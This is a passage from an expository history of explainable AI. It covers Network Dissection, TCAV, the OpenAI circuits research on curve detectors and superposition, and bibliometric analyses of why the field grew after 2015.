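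If the score is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector, and the program labels it with its highest-scoring concept. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 3,000, and 400 pixels are in both. The score is 400/3,600, or 0.11. The threshold is lenient, because an overlap of 160 pixels would also be enough, with 84% of the marked area outside the lamps. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

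"Network Dissection" (2017) used workers on Mechanical Turk to check its program's labels for what individual units detect. The check used units that people had found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, workers accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because the program's list of labels had few suitable words for simple colours and textures. The program can't identify what a unit detects if the list has no label for it.

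Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are more meaningful than random combinations of units, because earlier research had found that the two seemed equally meaningful. They replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation, which loses no information. For example, if one unit detects lamps and another detects wheels, a rotation can turn them into their sum and their difference, neither of which detects just one thing. The next layer can reverse the rotation, so the network's answers stay the same, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

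This is good evidence that training tends to align individual units with concepts, at least for the concepts on the list. It also shows that equally accurate networks can differ greatly in how readable their units are. Across different designs, deeper networks generally had more detectors, which doesn't fit the idea that better models must be harder to interpret. One exception was batch normalisation, a common technique for speeding up training, which slightly raised AlexNet's accuracy but greatly reduced its number of detectors.

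In this work, "interpretability" means the number of different concepts that a layer's units detect. This is closest to what Lipton called decomposability. DARPA's explainable AI programme helped fund a longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), although a list of units and labels would mean little to the programme's intended users.

### Stripes and zebras

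Researchers could use Network Dissection to find a unit that detects stripes, but not to learn whether stripes affect the answer "zebra". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) shows how to measure that effect directly, for a concept the user chooses. Been Kim had helped develop some of the tests that saliency maps failed, and the paper gives those failures as a reason for trying a different method.

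To test the importance of stripes, a user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. A program runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to separate the layer's outputs for the two sets. The *concept activation vector*, *v*, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. It may combine many units, so the method doesn't need a single unit that represents stripes.

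If f(x) is the list of values in that layer for a photograph *x*, and *h* calculates the zebra score from those values, the sensitivity of the score to stripes is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

This is how fast the zebra score rises as the layer's values move in the direction of stripes. With only two values, a gradient of (2, 1) and a vector of (0.6, 0.8) give a sensitivity of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The final result is the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"), which is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity:

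TCAV = number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0 / number of zebra photographs.

A score of 0.9 means that more "stripiness" would raise the zebra score for 90% of the photographs. It doesn't show by how much, because a tiny positive sensitivity counts the same as a large one.

Even a meaningless set of photographs produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this check removed a misleadingly high score linking dots to zebras. Some of the remaining results for two of Google's networks were expected, such as the links between stripes and zebras and between red and fire engines. The results also showed a strong link between "female" and aprons, although nobody had given the networks labels for gender.

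The researchers also tested TCAV on a question whose answer they could check. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then removed the captions to find out whether a network depended on the picture or the words. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty workers on Mechanical Turk tried to answer the same question from saliency maps. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is strong evidence against relying on saliency maps for this purpose, but weaker evidence that TCAV is better, since nobody asked the workers to interpret TCAV scores.

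Kim and colleagues intended TCAV for people with little knowledge of machine learning, and tried it with a doctor. The model graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and often graded mild cases as 2 instead of 1. TCAV showed that the model's score for grade 1 was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1. She could have done so in Caruana's additive model by redrawing a curve, but TCAV only identified the problem. It also can't find problems that users don't think to test for.

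### Three claims about circuits

In March 2020 a group at OpenAI went further and tried to explain how a network computes its concepts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, compared their work to early biology under the microscope. They asked what would happen if researchers spent thousands of hours tracing single units and weights, and made three claims that they called speculative:

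1. **Features** are the basic units of neural networks, and people can understand them. A feature here is a property that the network detects, such as a curve, and it corresponds to a direction: a single unit or a combination of units in one layer.
2. **Circuits** are groups of features joined by weights, and people can understand these too.
3. **Universality:** similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

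"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) deliberately states its claims about neural networks strongly. It follows the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839, two of which were right and one badly wrong.

Their main example was a family of units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each member of the family prefers a different orientation. The group offered seven kinds of evidence:

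| Evidence | What they found |
|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Images constructed to excite the units contain curves |
| Photographs | The photographs that excite a unit most contain curves in its orientation |
| Artificial images | The units respond to drawn curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
| Rotation | As a photograph turns, one unit's response fades and the next one's begins |
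| Incoming weights | The weights can be read as a method for detecting curves |
| Later use | Units for circles and spirals use the curve detectors as expected |
| Reconstruction | Weights set by hand produce similar detectors |

The first four kinds concern what a unit responds to, as earlier research had, and the last three concern the mechanism. A curve detector gets most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer. The weights from each simpler detector form a 5 by 5 grid, with one number for each position. If both detectors respond to the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid lie along a curve. If they respond to opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The curve detector therefore adds up small pieces of curve that lie along a larger curve, and subtracts pieces that bend the wrong way.

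In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined one of these units in more detail. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's responses. The strongest responses were almost all to curves. But strong responses were rare, and the unit responded weakly or not at all to most of the images he labelled as curves. The group attributed this partly to labelling errors, because the unit seemed to pick up faint curves that he had missed. When they weighted each response by its strength, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They also found that tiny changes to a drawn curve could greatly change the response. The name "curve detector" is therefore a reasonable but incomplete description of the unit.

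The reconstruction is more convincing because it tests whether the proposed method is enough to reproduce the original units' responses. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues found that their handmade units and the originals responded similarly to drawn curves across a range of sizes and orientations.

### From car parts to dogs

Later layers combine the simpler features to detect objects. One unit in the middle of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining units in the previous layer that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights also depend on position, so windows raise its activation at the top of the region it covers and wheels raise it at the bottom. The network also has separate series of units for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. Each series suppresses the other, and a later unit combines them to detect a head facing either way.

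Olah and colleagues found that, in the layer after the car detector, the network spread the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. They had expected another car unit there. They called this spreading *superposition* and thought it let the network represent more features than it has units.

Suppose, for example, that one unit has a value of 1 for long-haired dogs, another has a value of 1 for short-haired dogs, and both have a value of 1 for cars. A later unit can detect cars by adding the two values, subtracting 1 and changing negative results to zero. Either kind of dog alone then gives 0 and a car gives 1, so two units carry three features. A photograph of both kinds of dog would also give 1, so the arrangement works only if such photographs are rare.

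### Mixed units, chosen examples and slow work

Superposition makes it hard to interpret a network one unit at a time. Olah and colleagues described a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, the same unit that had puzzled Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert in 2017. They called such units *polysemantic* and admitted that they were a major obstacle. If two connected units each have five meanings, a single weight may stand for 25 different connections. They could only hope that researchers would be able to "unfold" a network into purer features or train networks without mixed units.

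Another objection is that a few well-chosen examples can make a network look tidier than it is. The group replied that after thousands of hours of study, they believed most units, or at least some other directions in each layer, were understandable. *Zoom In* gave no count. The group later sorted the 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers into families and let readers inspect the weights, which makes it harder to hide awkward cases. But they had looked at many of the units for only a few minutes, and found no simple description for many in the fifth layer. They had seen only curve detectors and one other family in several networks, and called this evidence for universality anecdotal.

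The work was also slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors and spent months, even though their article concentrates on ten units in a network of about 10,000. They argued, however, that the basic function of a family of units is usually clear at a glance from constructed images and photographs, and that the long study had mostly confirmed their first impression. That is reassuring for curve detectors, but a first impression can be wrong for other units, as it was for the one that seemed to detect dogs' heads but responded to fur.

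### Explanation as natural science

Olah and colleagues answered the criticism that such work was too qualitative by pointing out that the discovery of cells had been qualitative too. They also proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making claims about it that an experiment could prove false. By this standard, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change. Other researchers wanted benchmarks for explanation methods or, as DARPA had, experiments with users.

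This standard tests faithfulness more directly than asking whether an explanation is convincing or useful. Unlike MYCIN's rules or a counterfactual, a diagram of weights between curve detectors is for other researchers. It would not help a loan applicant contest a decision, and it doesn't explain why the network classified a particular photograph as a husky. The group accepted that claims about circuits are much narrower than claims about a whole model, but hoped researchers could eventually build the larger claims from the smaller ones.

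This line of research is now known as *mechanistic interpretability*, and much of it concerns language models. One of its main tools is the *sparse autoencoder*, which is meant to undo superposition. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's values as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a list that is longer than the number of units:

values ≈ a<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>d<sub>n</sub>,

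where each *d* is a learned direction and most of the *a*'s are zero for any one input. Ideally, each direction has a single meaning even if the units do not.

After researchers had used such tools to extract features from language models, Gorton (2024) applied them to the early layers of InceptionV1, using two to eight times as many features as units. In June 2024, Gorton reported that at least some of the units people had been unable to interpret helped to represent features that people could interpret. This partly fulfils the hope of unfolding the network, but only for the first five layers of an image-recognition network that was already about ten years old.

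## Why the field grew so fast after 2015

By 2020 explainable AI was a large field, and the researchers who studied circuits were a small part of it. Nauta and colleagues searched twelve leading computer science conferences for work on explaining machine learning models. They found five papers from 2014 and three from 2015, but 353 from the next five years. Researchers have credited this growth to the success of neural networks, a funding programme, a European law and several other causes. Most of these causes date from the same few years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

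### How much the field grew

The number of papers at the twelve conferences rose steadily from 2016 and increased especially sharply in 2018. The rise was exponential at some conferences, but not overall. Adadi and Berrada (2018), in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, had found exponential growth in a broader search. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, counted works from 2012 to 2019 in Scopus, a database of academic publications. In their view, there was a need for interpretable models throughout those years, but interest in techniques for explaining AI spread through the research community only in 2017.

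Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, assembled a much larger collection of papers, through the end of 2022. Computer science papers dominate the collection, and their number grew in most years. In other fields, the biggest jumps came in 2016, 2018 and 2021, and the number of medical papers grew exponentially. The 2016 jump took relatively few papers because it started from a small base.

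Two counts from 2026 place more of the growth later. *Multiplex coupling* (Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano, 2026) counts Scopus articles with "XAI" or its full name in the title. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAlex, a free database, and reports very few papers before 2018 and a steep rise after 2020.

| Collection | How the researchers found papers | Papers | Years |
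|---|---|---|---|
| Adadi and Berrada | Words such as "interpretable" and "black box" combined with AI terms, then the papers' references and citations | 381 | 2004–2018 |
| Nauta and colleagues | Forms of "explain" and "interpret" in titles at twelve conferences | 361 | 2014–2020 |
| Jacovi | At least two of 20 keywords in the title or abstract, plus other people's lists and citations | 5,199 | To 2022 |
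| Aria and colleagues | "XAI" or its full name in the titles of English articles | 3,629 | 2017–2025 |
| Shrinivasa and colleagues | "XAI", "explainability" or a similar term in the title, abstract or keywords | 1,521 | 2016–2025 |

The totals differ mainly because the searches used different methods. A search for "explain" and "interpret" in titles misses *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, one of the best-known tests of explanation methods. Jacovi searched abstracts too, but required two keywords because a single match could mislead. For example, "Xai" is also a personal name. Aria and colleagues left out conference papers, which many AI researchers prefer to journal articles. Shrinivasa and colleagues started with exactly 3,000 records, which looks like a download limit, and discarded about half. They mention two earlier studies that analysed 4,781 and 13,961 publications.

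When the field seems to have begun also depends on how one searches for papers. For *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vilone and Longo (2020) reached older work by following the reference lists of papers found through Google Scholar. The roughly 350 papers they collected are scattered through the 1970s and 1980s, become more common in the 1990s and again from 2000, and form a recognised body of research after 2010. A search for "XAI" would miss most of the early papers because they rarely used the term.

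### The spread of the name

Some of the recorded growth therefore reflects a change of vocabulary. The term "explainable AI" dates from 2004, but Aria and colleagues found no articles from 2015 or 2016, although their search covered both years. The earliest they found was from 2017, a year after DARPA had chosen the name for its programme. Nauta and colleagues suggest that they found so few papers from 2014 and 2015 partly because researchers were not yet using such terms. According to Jacovi, researchers had converged by the end of 2022 on keywords that made it possible to find their papers automatically with some confidence.

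Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) observed in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* that data scientists preferred the term "interpretability", while most policy documents used "explainability".

A shared name may also have encouraged new work by making related papers easier to find and giving organisers a theme. Adadi and Berrada list six workshops on explanation in 2018 alone, at meetings on subjects as different as robotics, automated planning and user interfaces. Researchers who already had suitable results could now send them to a workshop on XAI, and others had a reason to produce some. The counts can't separate this effect from relabelling, since both add papers with the same words in their titles.

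### Causes that arrived together

The main events that people have proposed as causes fall close together:

| Proposed cause | Main dates |
|---|---|
| Opaque models became the most accurate | AlexNet's win in 2012 |
| AI research as a whole expanded | Faster growth after 2015 |
| Public disputes over biased scores | The COMPAS investigation in 2016 |
| The GDPR | Adopted in 2016, applied from 2018 |
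| DARPA's money | Call for proposals in 2016, work from May 2017 |
| Free software | LIME in 2016, SHAP in 2017, TreeExplainer in 2019 |
| Demand from companies | No clear start; FICO's competition in 2018 |

Papers usually take months to write and review, so most of those published in 2016 must have been under way before the GDPR, the COMPAS investigation or DARPA's call could have influenced them. These events might explain why the growth continued, but they don't explain well how it began.

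Opaque models became successful early enough that they could explain the growth. Vilone and Longo consider the popularity of machine learning, and of deep learning in particular, the main reason for the increase. Beaudouin and colleagues date the subject's revival to 2016 and also list deep learning first among the reasons, followed by the GDPR and the needs of industrial users. Researchers' citations are better evidence for this explanation than these statements. According to Jacovi, six of the ten computer science papers that XAI papers in computer science cited most introduced methods designed for neural networks.

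However, opaque models alone had not been enough to create a large field. Beaudouin and colleagues quote a 1993 warning that nobody would use neural networks in critical applications without being convinced they were reliable. Researchers were already extracting rules from networks by then, but the subject stayed small. After 2012 many more people had a network to explain, and some of those networks were used to make decisions that mattered to the public. Rapid growth began four years after AlexNet, which is a reasonable time for the models to spread and for the first heatmap methods to attract users.

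### The growth of AI research as a whole

XAI could have grown simply because AI research did. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024, grouped into five subfields: general AI, computer vision, machine learning, language, and web search. The number of papers grew faster in all five after 2015, and the number of authors increased too. They don't treat XAI as a separate subfield, but their 13 conferences include ten of the twelve that Nauta and colleagues searched.

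General growth can't be the whole explanation, as a rough calculation shows. Nauta and colleagues found an average of four papers a year in 2014 and 2015 and about 71 a year from 2016 to 2020, nearly 18 times as many. Suppose the 13 conferences' output had grown by the same factor and had stayed at least that high from 2021 to 2023, as the trend reported by Li and colleagues implies. For the total not to exceed 106,622, they could have published at most about 730 papers a year combined in 2014 and 2015. That is about 56 per conference, but large AI conferences were already accepting hundreds.

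Explanation therefore took up a growing share of AI papers, or at least of their titles. But the general growth of AI research was partly tied to the success of opaque models. Li and colleagues think deep learning, larger data sets and open data probably drove the expansion of all five subfields. If so, the same advances produced the networks that needed explaining and drew in many of the people who wrote about them.

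### Government money, law and public disputes

The size of DARPA's programme limited its direct contribution. To write a tenth of the papers in Jacovi's collection, each of its 11 development teams would have had to produce about 47. A large team could do that over several years, but the other nine-tenths would still need explaining. DARPA had also funded this kind of work before. Beaudouin and colleagues mention Explainable Expert Systems, a framework that Swartout and colleagues developed in a DARPA programme in 1991, and no comparable boom followed.

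DARPA's indirect influence was probably greater. In 2018, Adadi and Berrada named the researchers it funded as one of the two most prominent groups in XAI. DARPA's choice of the name may also have helped it spread, since it appeared in article titles from 2017, but other sources could have spread it at the same time. None of these counts recorded which papers acknowledged DARPA's support, so they can't measure the effect of its funding.

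The evidence that the GDPR helped the field grow comes mostly from what researchers wrote about their motives. Vilone and Longo said that Article 22 introduced a right to an explanation, a claim that lawyers disputed at the time. This belief could have motivated research even if it was wrong. But authors often mention a law in an introduction to show that their subject is important, and they might have done the same work without the law.

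The citations suggest that computer scientists read little law. *Accountable Algorithms* received 44.4% of the citations in Jacovi's list of the law papers that XAI papers in computer science cited most. The percentages in the list are consistent with a total of only 54 citations, 24 of them to that article. However, the list understates the influence of legal questions, because the database put Goodman and Flaxman's paper on the GDPR under mathematics, where it was among the papers that XAI papers in mathematics cited most.

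The geography of XAI research is no clearer as evidence of whether the European law drove the field's growth. Shrinivasa and colleagues found that the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany contributed most to XAI. The law should have had its strongest effect in Europe, but it also reaches beyond Europe, so American research doesn't count strongly against its influence. Comparing growth across countries before and after 2016 would be a better test.

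The other prominent group that Adadi and Berrada identified was the community around FAT*, an annual conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Its fifth meeting, in February 2018, had more than 500 participants and more than 70 papers. The conference is therefore older than the COMPAS investigation, though the dispute gave this community a famous example and perhaps many new members. XAI researchers in computer science also read about the dispute. In Jacovi's lists, the criminologists' rejoinder to ProPublica is among the papers classed as psychology that they cited most.

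### Companies and free software

According to Adadi and Berrada, companies including Microsoft and FICO were promoting or developing explainable products by 2018. Beaudouin and colleagues write that an industrial customer might pay for such products because it needs explanations to have a system certified as safe, or because it wants to know which factors caused an outcome in order to act on it. Banks and payment companies also backed their own research, some of it through a research chair on explainable AI for detecting money laundering.

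Companies did not all agree on the value of XAI. Adadi and Berrada report that Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, questioned it because people are not very good at explaining their decisions either. He thought that users could judge a system's credibility by observing its results over time. Commercial demand also has no clear starting date. The telecoms industry was using explanations of single predictions by 2008, long before the field's rapid growth, and most of the examples from 2018 came after that growth had begun.

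The evidence that free software helped the field grow is stronger, at least for the later growth outside computer science. Aria and colleagues grouped 3,488 articles by their keywords and found that many of the later papers applied a few well-known tools, as would be expected if ready-made versions of LIME and SHAP mattered. SHAP was among the most characteristic keywords of three of the 29 topics, one of which concerned financial fraud, and Grad-CAM was characteristic of another. In Jacovi's collection, the paper on TreeExplainer was also among the ten computer science XAI papers that papers from other fields cited most.

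The pandemic complicates this explanation for 2021. Aria and colleagues grouped 108 articles under the topic of COVID-19, and researchers who wrote about diagnosing the disease would have had a reason to publish that year regardless of what software was available.

General growth in AI was too small to explain the increase by itself. DARPA's money came too late to start it, and free software explains the later applications better than the first papers. The effects of the GDPR, the COMPAS dispute and DARPA's call are hard to separate, because all three began in 2016 and a single paper could cite all of them. Opaque models are the best-supported common cause, since they created the practical problem that the law, the money and the software addressed. Growth might still have been much slower without one of the other causes.

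### How little new work cited the old

Rapid growth brought in many people who knew little of the earlier research. In *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, Cunningham and Greene (2024) measured how much the newer areas of XAI drew on older ones. They started from Jacovi's collection and added papers that cited or were cited by more than one paper in it, which let them include older work that lacked the modern vocabulary. The resulting network had 20,604 papers, published between 1889 and 2023, and 306,668 citations between them.

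For each year, a program grouped papers with many citations among them into research areas, then matched the groups with those of earlier years to see which grew, split or dissolved. It found 435 areas in all. Cunningham and Greene measured the flow of knowledge between two areas, A and B, as

citations between A and B / (papers in A × papers in B).

If A has 100 papers and B has 50, for example, there are 5,000 possible pairs, and 100 citations give a rate of 2%.

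An area counted as a foundation if it had lasted a long time and had linked many other areas between 2000 and 2010. Most of the foundations were in computer science, statistics and psychology. The contemporary areas each had more than 50 papers, with an average age of six years or less. Papers in these areas cited the foundations to a limited extent, and the amount varied even between similar subjects. Computer vision papers relied more on recently prominent work than on the foundations. Among the areas concerned with fairness, papers on discrimination cited the methodological foundations more than papers on hate speech and gender bias did.

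People may still have known the older ideas even when they rarely cited the original work. Someone who uses SHAP may cite Lundberg and Lee but not Shapley, and someone who learned about contrastive explanation from Miller's survey may cite only Miller. Ideas can also become so common that they no longer form a separate area. Cunningham and Greene describe how an area of research on regression models dissolved after 2010 as papers in many other areas cited its work. Research on rule extraction, by contrast, separated from other work on neural networks before 2005, continued to grow, and was still a recognisable area in 2020.

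The most isolated areas included the diagnosis of COVID-19 from medical images (296 papers) and environmental research on subjects such as soil, water and nitrous oxide (107 papers). Isolated areas had a low rate of citation but could still have links with many others, as the COVID-19 area did with 165. Cunningham and Greene connect isolation with poor results. They cite a review by Roberts and colleagues, which found that none of the image-based systems for detecting COVID-19 was fit for clinical use because of serious flaws in method. They also cite Silva and Keller, who showed that strongly correlated features can produce explanations that conflict with what scientists know about atmospheric processes.

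Kumar and others had raised the problem of correlated features for Shapley values in 2020, so closer contact might have helped the environmental researchers. The COVID-19 example is weaker evidence. The review criticised the diagnostic systems, and researchers working in a hurry could have made the same mistakes even if they had read more widely.

Cunningham and Greene also looked for pairs of research areas that cited each other less than their subjects and other citations would predict. One such pair was counterfactual explanations and research on brain scans. Part of the reason may be technical, since Wachter and colleagues had admitted that their method did not yet work well for images.

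Aria and colleagues found a similar division in the later literature. They grouped articles by the works they cited and again by keywords, then checked which groups overlapped. Articles that built on Grad-CAM and related methods were linked to topics such as brain tumours and plant diseases, while those that built on decision trees were linked to remote sensing and fraud detection. The largest group drew on surveys and conceptual papers, including research on how people explain things, and its only stable link was to the topic of explainability. All these links were among the 20, out of 50 in the study, that stayed the same when the researchers changed a setting. Methods spread to other fields much more easily than the debate about what counts as a good explanation.

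### The most-cited papers

LIME and SHAP top Jacovi's list of the computer science papers cited most by computer science papers on XAI. They are followed by Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet, Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper on definitions, layer-wise relevance propagation, Miller's survey and DeepLIFT. Eight of the ten are post hoc methods. None concerns readable models, the DARPA programme, circuits or tests that explanation methods failed. Together the ten received only about 6.5% of the citations, so researchers drew mostly on other work.

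The division by field hides some important work, because the database classed Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper and Kim and colleagues' paper on concept activation vectors as mathematics. Both were among the most cited papers in that category. Papers outside computer science tended to cite different work. Apart from TreeExplainer, the XAI papers they cited most were largely about statistical measures, such as variable importance in random forests.

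Shrinivasa and colleagues ranked papers by total citations and got quite different results. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' survey came first with 8,402, just ahead of Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes with 8,270. Adadi and Berrada's survey was third and LIME fourth. SHAP was not in the top ten, probably because the search required terms that its title and abstract don't contain. Rudin's high rank shows that the argument for readable models was widely known, but not how many people accepted it, since authors also cite papers they disagree with. Nor do citations of a survey show that researchers used the methods it describes, because they can cite it just to introduce XAI.
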